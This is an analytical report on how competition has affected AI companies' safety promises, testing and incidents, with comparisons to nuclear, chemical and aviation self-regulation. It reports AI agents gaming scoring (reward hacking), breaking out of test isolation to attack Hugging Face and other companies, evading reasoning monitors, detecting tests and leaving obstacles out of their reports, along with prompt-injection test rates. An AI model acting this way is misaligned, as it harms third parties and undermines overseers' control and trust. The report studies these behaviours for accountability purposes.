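The empty column means that nobody outside the companies has seen one of these checks work. That doesn't prove the checks are useless, because a board could block a dangerous plan without telling anyone.

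### The promise to help a rival

In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with too little time for safety precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

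If OpenAI kept this promise, there would be one fewer competitor at the most dangerous moment. The promise would also be the most expensive in the industry to keep, because OpenAI sells little besides AI.

The condition that triggers OpenAI's promise no longer looks remote. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that another year or two of progress at the current rate would probably produce AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Anthropic's best model was then slightly ahead of OpenAI's. But OpenAI can reply that it is just as close to AGI, or that Anthropic isn't careful enough to deserve help. The promise therefore applies most clearly when one careful project is far ahead and there is hardly a race to stop. It would do the most good in a close race, but then OpenAI can always find a reason to continue.

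OpenAI has not publicly treated any rival as meeting the condition in its charter. The closest it has come to assisting one was in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models for signs of misalignment and published the results. No outside body enforces the charter, and OpenAI itself decides whether the condition has been met and it must stop competing.

### A fifth of the computing power

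In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years.

This promise is easier to check than the charter's because it contains a number. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, which would be only 2% of the total once the company's supply had grown tenfold. Even so, people familiar with the team's work told reporters in 2024 that it never came close to getting its share, and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had struggled for computing power.

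The team wanted the same chips as the people building and serving products, though there was no emergency and no rival was about to win. Competition can lead a company to break a promise through many small decisions about resources, without anyone deciding to break it.

### What each company will do if a rival is careless

A week after Leike left, 16 companies signed commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signers included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. They also promised that in extreme cases they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below limits they had set themselves. This promise contains no exception for a company whose rivals are careless.

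The leading American signers published frameworks, although xAI had only a draft ready by the February 2025 deadline. But the companies' documents now include what the Seoul text leaves out.

| Company and date of the text | Operative words | What a careless rival changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "we may adjust our requirements" | OpenAI may weaken its safeguards, within limits |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" | Google may not adopt the safeguards it recommends |
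| Anthropic, July 2026 | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | Anthropic has no duty to meet the standard it recommends for the industry |

OpenAI's clause applies when another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that the danger would then exist anyway, so its own precautions would achieve less. Before lowering them, it promises to confirm that the rival has done this, announce the change, and ensure it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

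The last condition offers little protection if a rival has almost no safeguards, because OpenAI could then drop nearly all of its own and still be the more protective of the two. A third company with the same rule could then follow. Only the condition about overall risk might prevent this, but each company could argue that it adds little to that risk.

Google DeepMind instead argues that its precautions would protect society only if other developers took similar ones, so it treats its own as recommendations for the whole industry.

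The frameworks also differ in what each company commits to at the start. OpenAI keeps its safeguards until a rival behaves badly. If every company followed this rule, all would start out careful, but a single careless one could free the rest from their commitments. Google DeepMind and Anthropic accept the stricter standard only when others do. If every company waited for the others, none would have to adopt the standard first, even if all wanted to be careful.

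### Anthropic's revision

Anthropic's earlier commitments were stronger and did not depend on what other companies did. Its first policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

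Anthropic replaced that policy on February 24, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026). Semafor reported that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member defended the change as a move away from binding the company in advance.

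Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July update, gives the fullest explanation. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore gave up the promise because it expected this pressure, before competition forced it to choose. That is more honest than keeping a promise it no longer meant to honor, but it is discouraging because the promise was written for that kind of pressure.

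Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, its term for those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
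| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can contain the risk | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |

Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Most of the models described earlier predict the greatest danger in such a race, and since leads last a few weeks, Anthropic may well be in one. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but doesn't promise to.

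The new policy restrains Amodei in one useful way. He and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide together whether a risk is acceptable, but if their case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that other companies would create anyway, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve it. So someone other than the chief executive has to accept that argument, which is the easiest excuse for a racing company to make. The weakness is that the same officer makes judgment calls about how to interpret the policy, presumably including whether a case relies on rivals heavily enough to need approval.

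Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy in less than three years. Some changes increased outside scrutiny, such as the April 2026 update that let the Trust demand an external review of the company's risk reports. But the board can approve any revision without the Trust's consent, as long as it consults the Trust first. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which might have made such promises harder to abandon. But Anthropic addresses that law in a separate document, so the law doesn't require it to follow its voluntary policy.

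### A threshold reached

The revised policy faced its first serious test in November 2026. One of its thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and if the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compares this with the company's statement a day earlier that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about the pace of research as a whole.

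The evaluator METR, which had seen an unredacted version of Anthropic's August report, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from the report's figures. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the line by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic deserves credit for not waiting for clearer data, but Zinner notes that the company has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check the decision.

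Under the old policy, if a model caused a dramatic acceleration, Anthropic would have had to put specified safeguards in place before continuing. The new policy separates what Anthropic thinks every developer should be able to show at that point from what Anthropic itself plans to do.

| Danger | Recommended for every developer | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model | A strong argument that even thieves backed by a leading state could not use it to make catastrophe much more likely | Ambitious research projects on security |
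| Misuse by insiders | A strong argument that nobody with full access, including the chief executive, could use it that way either | Record all critical development work and have AI search the records for trouble |
| Misalignment | A strong argument that the models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause catastrophe | Systematic tests of the models' behavior and of the testing methods |

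Unlike the recommendations, which require a result, Anthropic's plan mostly requires effort. The company could carry out every item in the plan, find its models still unsafe, and continue without breaking its word. It would have to describe the findings in a report that at least one independent expert reviews. As of mid-November, Anthropic was still working out what meeting the threshold implied.

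### Promises kept and releases held back

The companies have kept some of their promises, including a few that were burdensome. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter protections its policy required for models able to help amateurs make biological weapons, although it had not established that the model could do this. Eight days earlier it had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, reasoning that amateurs were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a model than by stealing one. That reasoning is plausible, but a company will rarely miss its own standard if it can change the standard a week before it applies.

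Anthropic has also kept to the procedures in its newer policy. It promised reports on risk every three to six months, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appeared in August, six months after the previous one. It also aimed to develop, by January 2027, an automated method of finding ways around its safeguards that worked at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this target in October 2026. Anthropic was only moderately confident of meeting the target when it set it, so the target was not a formality. But better safeguards against misuse also make a model easier to sell, so competition gave Anthropic no reason to abandon the work.

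Holding back a finished product is a harder test. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because it was much better than earlier models at attacking computer systems. It gave the model to selected organizations so that they could fix their software first. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. The danger was therefore real enough to justify some caution. Two months after the restricted release, Anthropic began selling a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

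The restriction is good evidence that a leading company will give up sales to prevent a serious and visible harm. It is weaker evidence about catastrophe from misalignment. Anthropic had a clear lead in this ability at the time, so it was unlikely to lose many customers by waiting. Hackers using the model would also have caused damage within weeks, and everyone would have known whose model it was. Anthropic limited only who could use the model, not how fast it developed the next one. Amodei used the episode to argue that governments should have the power to block dangerous releases, which suggests he did not expect every company to make the same choice.

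OpenAI has delayed releases too. In 2019, when it had few commercial rivals, it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months over fears of misuse. In the summer of 2025 it postponed a model with public weights to run more safety tests, and released it within a month. No frontier developer is publicly known to have stopped training a more capable model because it could not make the model safe.

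### Whether stopping alone would help

Anthropic defends its revision by arguing that a promise to stop unilaterally only hands the lead to less careful companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the world would mainly lose the "race to the top" on safety that Anthropic's founders hoped to start. He says he asks people who accept a job because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this effect is strong, and strongest when Anthropic is in the lead.

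This is a reasonable account of how one company could improve others, but it works best for precautions that rivals can copy without falling behind, such as a testing method or a policy that employees like. A rival that copied a six-month pause would fall behind. And once the leading companies had frameworks, the clauses about careless rivals spread among them along with the safeguards.

The evidence also doesn't fully support the claim that a lone pause would make the world less safe. In Gan's model, near-total restraint by one of three companies cut the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points. A pause would increase the danger only if the safety work or influence lost because of it would have reduced the risk by more than that. A company that stopped building stronger models could continue safety research on the ones it had. Its results would go out of date, but not in the first few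 months.

The defense is more convincing against an open-ended promise to pause. A company that stopped for years would lose its customers and most of its researchers, and could no longer influence anyone. It could avoid this by promising a fixed pause of, say, three months whenever it crossed a threshold without the safeguards it recommends to others. At the current rate of progress, it would probably lose its lead but survive. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, though it also has about $800 billion in computing commitments.

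A limited promise of this kind might also make rivals more willing to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, even a modest chance that the rival will follow is enough reason for a leader to slow down. Rivals can respond only to restraint they expect or can see, and a company that withdraws its promise to pause gives them less reason to expect restraint.

Amodei does leave in place one promise that doesn't depend on what competitors do. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But he sets no threshold for that judgment and names nobody outside the company who could make it.

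## How the companies have behaved, as seen from outside

Outsiders have no say in when a company stops, but they can check some of what it does in the meantime. They can find out how long it tests its models, read the documents it publishes about them, run the models themselves and sometimes investigate an accident.

### Testing before release

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023. By April 2025 it was giving some testers only days to evaluate new models, according to eight people who spoke to the Financial Times. They also said that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. In 2024, the Washington Post reported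 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week.

Shorter testing isn't always worse, since automated tests can do in days what once took people months. But automation wouldn't explain why the testers themselves thought the work had become less thorough.

In the same period, companies released several models without the usual document describing their safety tests. Google published its document for Gemini 2.5 Pro some weeks after releasing the model in March 2025. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and its safety document a month later. Even in 2026, OpenAI's document for GPT-5.4 did not cover the Pro version.

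The newest documents are much more candid. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz reviews what OpenAI disclosed about its November 2026 release. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Compared with the previous Astra, it is better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, shows more signs of knowing when it is being tested, and is more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released the model. Mowshowitz credits the company for disclosing this but doubts that the safeguards would be enough when they are needed most.

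These disclosures also make the length of testing less important than it was in 2023. If a model behaves well because it has detected the test, six more months of similar tests may reveal little.

Outside testers have not always been able to check a model before its release. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute found a general way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

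In September the institute was left out of testing several new OpenAI and Anthropic models, though it did test GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites reports that the White House had asked both companies to let American officials test the models first, so haste may not have been the reason this time.

### Grades for safety practices

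The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The indicators include whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities, how it protects whistleblowers and whether it has a credible plan for controlling AI more capable than people. The table shows the overall grades and three of the six areas. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

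| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− (0.88) | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− (0.87) | F | D− | F |
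| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The industry's weakest area is existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers thought the companies' efforts there were "entirely inadequate". They also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause unilaterally.

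The grades depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, so a company that did careful work in private would score badly. The reviewers worked from public documents and a survey that xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer. Some indicators are only loosely connected to safety, such as whether a company answered the Future of Life Institute's own survey, and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement the institute organized, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

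Other scorecards provide little independent check. The research group SaferAI rates companies' safety frameworks, but the index uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. AI Lab Watch, a separate tracker of companies' safety work, had not been updated since September 2025.

Another weakness is that OpenAI's grade for risk assessment reflected how much it tested, but not how safely it ran the tests. OpenAI ranked first because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with many outside testers. Within six weeks of the reviewers' evidence cutoff on June 3, 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken out of one of its safety tests and attacked another company.

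The large gaps between companies probably reflect real differences. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team or a procedure linking its danger thresholds to its release decisions. If xAI had either, it would have had good reason to say so.

### How often the models cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security company, avoids the problem of paperwork by testing the models directly. In December 2026 it published the results of 25 test scenarios in which an AI agent could cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives these rates:

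| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan argues that a model that cheats on small tasks is likely to cause bigger problems when more is at stake, because both can come from the same tendency. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the company says developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent with a thousand chances would cheat about eight times.

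The ranking changes in another test, in which attackers hide malicious instructions in material that the model reads. Two of Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, did best, following the instructions 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro followed them 64.7% of the time, and a model from the chipmaker Nvidia 94.3%. Google makes both the model that cheated most and the two that best resisted manipulation, so a single grade for the company can be misleading.

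Gray Swan says it funds its own public tests and controls the findings, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. It does have industry ties. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Nvidia helped develop 12 of its 17 tests. Nvidia still scored poorly, which suggests that its role did not win it favorable treatment. A greater concern is that GPT-6.2 Astra often detects when it is being tested, so it may cheat more in ordinary work than it did in Gray Swan's tests.

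### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could attack software and had meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other.

METR, the independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they were trying to find out from Hugging Face how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it.

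The agents seem to have been trying to get a passing score, not power or freedom. Most already had the answer they needed but wrongly expected the scoring to check how they got it too. Some recognized that attacking another company was outside their task but continued, while others refused to take part. So the incident is strong evidence that AI can do serious harm in pursuit of a trivial goal, though only weak evidence that it already has ambitions of its own.

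OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the attack. The sequence below comes from OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access during training |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to similar activity in a test, but they advise that the test need not stop |
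| July 4 to 6 | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI removes their access and repairs the system |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 to 21 | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, connects it to the attack and discloses its role |

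OpenAI already had a system that monitors agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the improved version it now uses would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Turning the system on would have cost far less than delaying a product.

At first OpenAI gave few details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoiding journalists' questions on July 23 because the investigation was still under way. The full account followed on August 26. By then OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release, moved staff to safety and security work, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. No frontier developer is publicly known to have interrupted training for safety on a larger scale.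 But the hold did not cover all training, and OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model two days later.

The changes seem to have had some effect. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task goes beyond what it is allowed to do. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did so 48.2% of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But a perfect score on a test designed around one incident doesn't show how a model would behave in a different situation. OpenAI now also requires models like Astra to pass an alignment test before its own staff can use them.

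The investigators had unusually good access but were not completely independent. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI to read them. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded its safeguards and its own investigation, and could remove confidential information from the report. METR acknowledges that it made some drafting choices because it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, but it stands by its conclusions.

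In October 2026, METR reported that it and Redwood had found several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring OpenAI was using in July.

### Similar failures at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organizations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that runs some of Anthropic's tests.

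Claude Opus 4.7 realized it was attacking a real company and continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself that it wasn't. A newer research model broke into its target, then stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic saw this as a tentative sign that newer models behave better, but three incidents are too few to establish a trend.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed two faults in the models. They had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. By then, the UK's AI Security Institute had reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

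Anthropic paused some tests and kept its riskier reinforcement learning tasks out of training for several weeks. It added automatic monitoring that can stop a test, and asked its outside testers to meet stricter standards.

Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion. If Anthropic had not searched its records, perhaps nobody would have found out. Counts of known incidents are therefore a poor way to compare companies, because a company that never looks for incidents will seem safer than one that does. The same problem affects METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases of agents clearly acting against their users' intentions.

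### Whether competition was to blame

All of these companies have rivals, so nobody can directly compare how a developer behaves with and without a race. The closest comparison is between OpenAI in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025. GPT-4 led for about a year, but by April 2025 several companies were close behind and OpenAI had shortened its testing. People involved in the testing said that rivals were the reason. This is fairly good evidence that competition led OpenAI to test less, although the sources were anonymous and OpenAI was also releasing models more often, each a smaller step than GPT-4 had been.

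The link to the incidents of 2026 is less direct. Anthropic admits that by spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and that some of them rewarded cheating or could not be completed honestly. To see what such tasks do to a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 flawed examples. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other organizations' systems. It had behaved much less badly before this training.

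Haste can plausibly make a model more dangerous, and Anthropic suspects that flawed tasks contributed to its own incidents. But Anthropic does not say that it hurried because of rivals. A company without competitors might also hurry if it saw little danger to itself, as in Gan's model.

Other causes of the incidents have even less to do with rivals. Any organization can misunderstand a contractor, and the OpenAI staff who let a test continue in June may not have understood what they had found.

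OpenAI and Anthropic both made the mistake of monitoring their safety tests less closely than some of their other uses of AI. Both had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, but that doesn't explain the lack of live monitoring, which could have alerted staff without affecting the results. Commercial priorities might explain it, since customers rarely see failures inside a test, though a company with no competitors would have much the same priorities.

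OpenAI and Anthropic have the two highest grades in the index and the lowest rates of cheating, although they depend most on AI and so would be expected to behave worst under financial pressure. Google, Meta and xAI received lower grades, even though they can all fall back on other businesses. Pressure from rivals therefore can't fully explain how the companies behave, and the beliefs of the people in charge probably matter a great deal.

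Being behind may matter more than being short of money, as in models where the company that is behind takes the greater risk. That would fit xAI, which trails the leaders and does badly on both measures. But the leading companies may score well because they have more safety staff, or because safety research helped them build better products. Nine companies are too few to tell these explanations apart.

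The case that competition weakened the companies' promises to pause is stronger than the case that it caused the break-ins. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have different owners and founders, yet all four weakened or dropped their promises to pause even if their rivals did not, and the first three have written rivals' conduct into their safety frameworks. The companies could be using their rivals as an excuse, though, and the promises also became more expensive to keep as AI revenue grew.

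The companies also slowed down for short periods despite the competition. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training because a model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, and it later temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It took these steps before the attack on Hugging Face had caused any public embarrassment. OpenAI's pause came after a public failure and was probably more expensive, but the company was soon competing again. It released GPT-6 Astra eight days after publishing its account of the incident.

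## Evidence from other dangerous industries

The leading AI companies have competed closely for only about three years. Companies in older industries have run dangerous technology for decades, and some of them managed to restrain each other. An accident in these industries could ruin a company or kill many people, but it could not end humanity. Their records are therefore a better guide to which safeguards work than to how people behave when everyone's life is at stake.

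### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Senator Gary Hart told a joint congressional hearing that it was the most serious nuclear power accident known anywhere in the world. Little radiation escaped, but the companies running other reactors concluded that another accident at any plant could close them all. By the end of the year, they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another.

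Rees named his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) after this predicament. Drawing on well over 100 interviews, he describes safety practices before the accident as appalling and INPO as a powerful force for change.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. Some of the team work at other companies' plants, so they know the shortcuts that operators take. The team watches the staff at work for about two weeks and then grades the plant. INPO does not publish the grades, but it reveals them to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face other executives whose businesses the plant puts at risk.

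Financial incentives add to the pressure. The operators insure their plants through a company they own jointly, which requires INPO membership and charges less for plants with good grades. Federal law also requires every reactor owner to help pay for harm to the public if any of them has a serious accident.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can shut a plant, backs up INPO. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO has twice shown the agency its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the agency ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored its peers therefore risked a shutdown as well as embarrassment.

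INPO and stricter regulation both arrived after the accident, so the record can't show how much either would have improved safety alone. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to the tougher regulation and to protesters who learned to diagnose each plant's faults, rather than to INPO. INPO's inspectors and the regulator's both missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

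Nuclear operators also hardly competed with each other, an advantage that AI companies lack. In the 1980s most American electricity companies had a local monopoly, and state officials set prices to cover their approved costs. A company could therefore close a reactor for repairs without losing customers to a more careless company, and could tell the others about its mistakes without helping a rival.

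### The chemical industry's promise

Chemical companies were similarly alarmed in 1984, when a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and people who lived far from a plant did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care, a program that all of its members, eventually about 180 companies, had to adopt.

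The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. As King and Lenox point out, a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, with no required outside check, and the association never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes.

King and Lenox tested the program with government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They calculated how much a plant of a given size and industry would normally emit, and measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below that level.

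Companies that polluted more than was typical for their line of business were more likely to be members. From 1990 on, members also improved more slowly than non-members by this measure. King and Lenox then estimated how much faster companies were cutting total emissions after the program began than before.

| Increase in the yearly rate of improvement after 1990 | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
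| Comparing companies | 11 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| Comparing individual plants | 13 percentage points | 6 percentage points |

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but comparing members with non-members shows that the program probably did not cause the drop. Without that comparison, a trade association could have credited its program with the progress.

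The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. The gap in relative improvement is not statistically significant when King and Lenox compare each company only with its own record. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier.

King and Lenox suggest that heavy polluters could join, benefit from the members' good reputation and change little, because outsiders could not tell careful members from careless ones. AI companies' shared promises carry the same risk. xAI and Z.ai, for example, signed the Seoul commitments but later received poor grades for their safety frameworks.

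The chemical companies eventually accepted stronger checks. By 2002 they had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later concluded that effective programs usually have impartial checks and the threat of regulation or public campaigns behind them, as he explains in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

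### Boeing, Airbus and the 737 MAX

Boeing and Airbus, which build most of the world's large passenger jets, compete for the same orders much as AI companies compete for customers. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, whose new engines were expected to cut fuel use by up to 15%. The next month, the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that Boeing would probably respond with a completely new plane later in the decade.

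*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) recounts that Boeing changed its mind within months, after American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. Boeing decided to put new engines on its existing 737 for about $3 billion, instead of developing a new design for $10 billion.

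The larger engines made the plane less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor, and most pilots did not know it existed. When the sensor failed, the software repeatedly forced the nose down. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

Boeing had received warnings. One engineer questioned the reliance on one sensor. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found that Boeing had dismissed or inadequately addressed such concerns while trying to hold down costs, stay on schedule and spare airlines the expense of simulator training.

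The crashes had cost Boeing almost $19 billion by January 2020, far more than it had saved by not designing a new plane. Even purely selfish managers would have fixed the software if they had understood the danger, but Boeing's managers assumed that pilots would cope. The self-preservation argument depends on developers knowing when their work is dangerous, but people under pressure to finish may not recognize the danger even when their own staff describe it to them.

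The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulated Boeing but let Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf. In 2016, one of these employees raised concerns within the company about the software activating repeatedly and about faulty sensor data, but did not report them to the FAA. In other cases, FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. After the first crash, the FAA drafted a review that found no breach of its rules, and the planes kept flying. The FAA grounded them three days after the second crash, by which time China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

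Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* presents the 737 MAX as a case of self-regulation failing under competitive pressure, and adds that commercial rivals rarely hold back. The documents support part of this. Competition from Airbus clearly explains why Boeing chose to update an old design and why it hurried, but it does not fully explain why Boeing neglected safety. Airbus faced the same competition and put new engines on its own jet without a comparable disaster.

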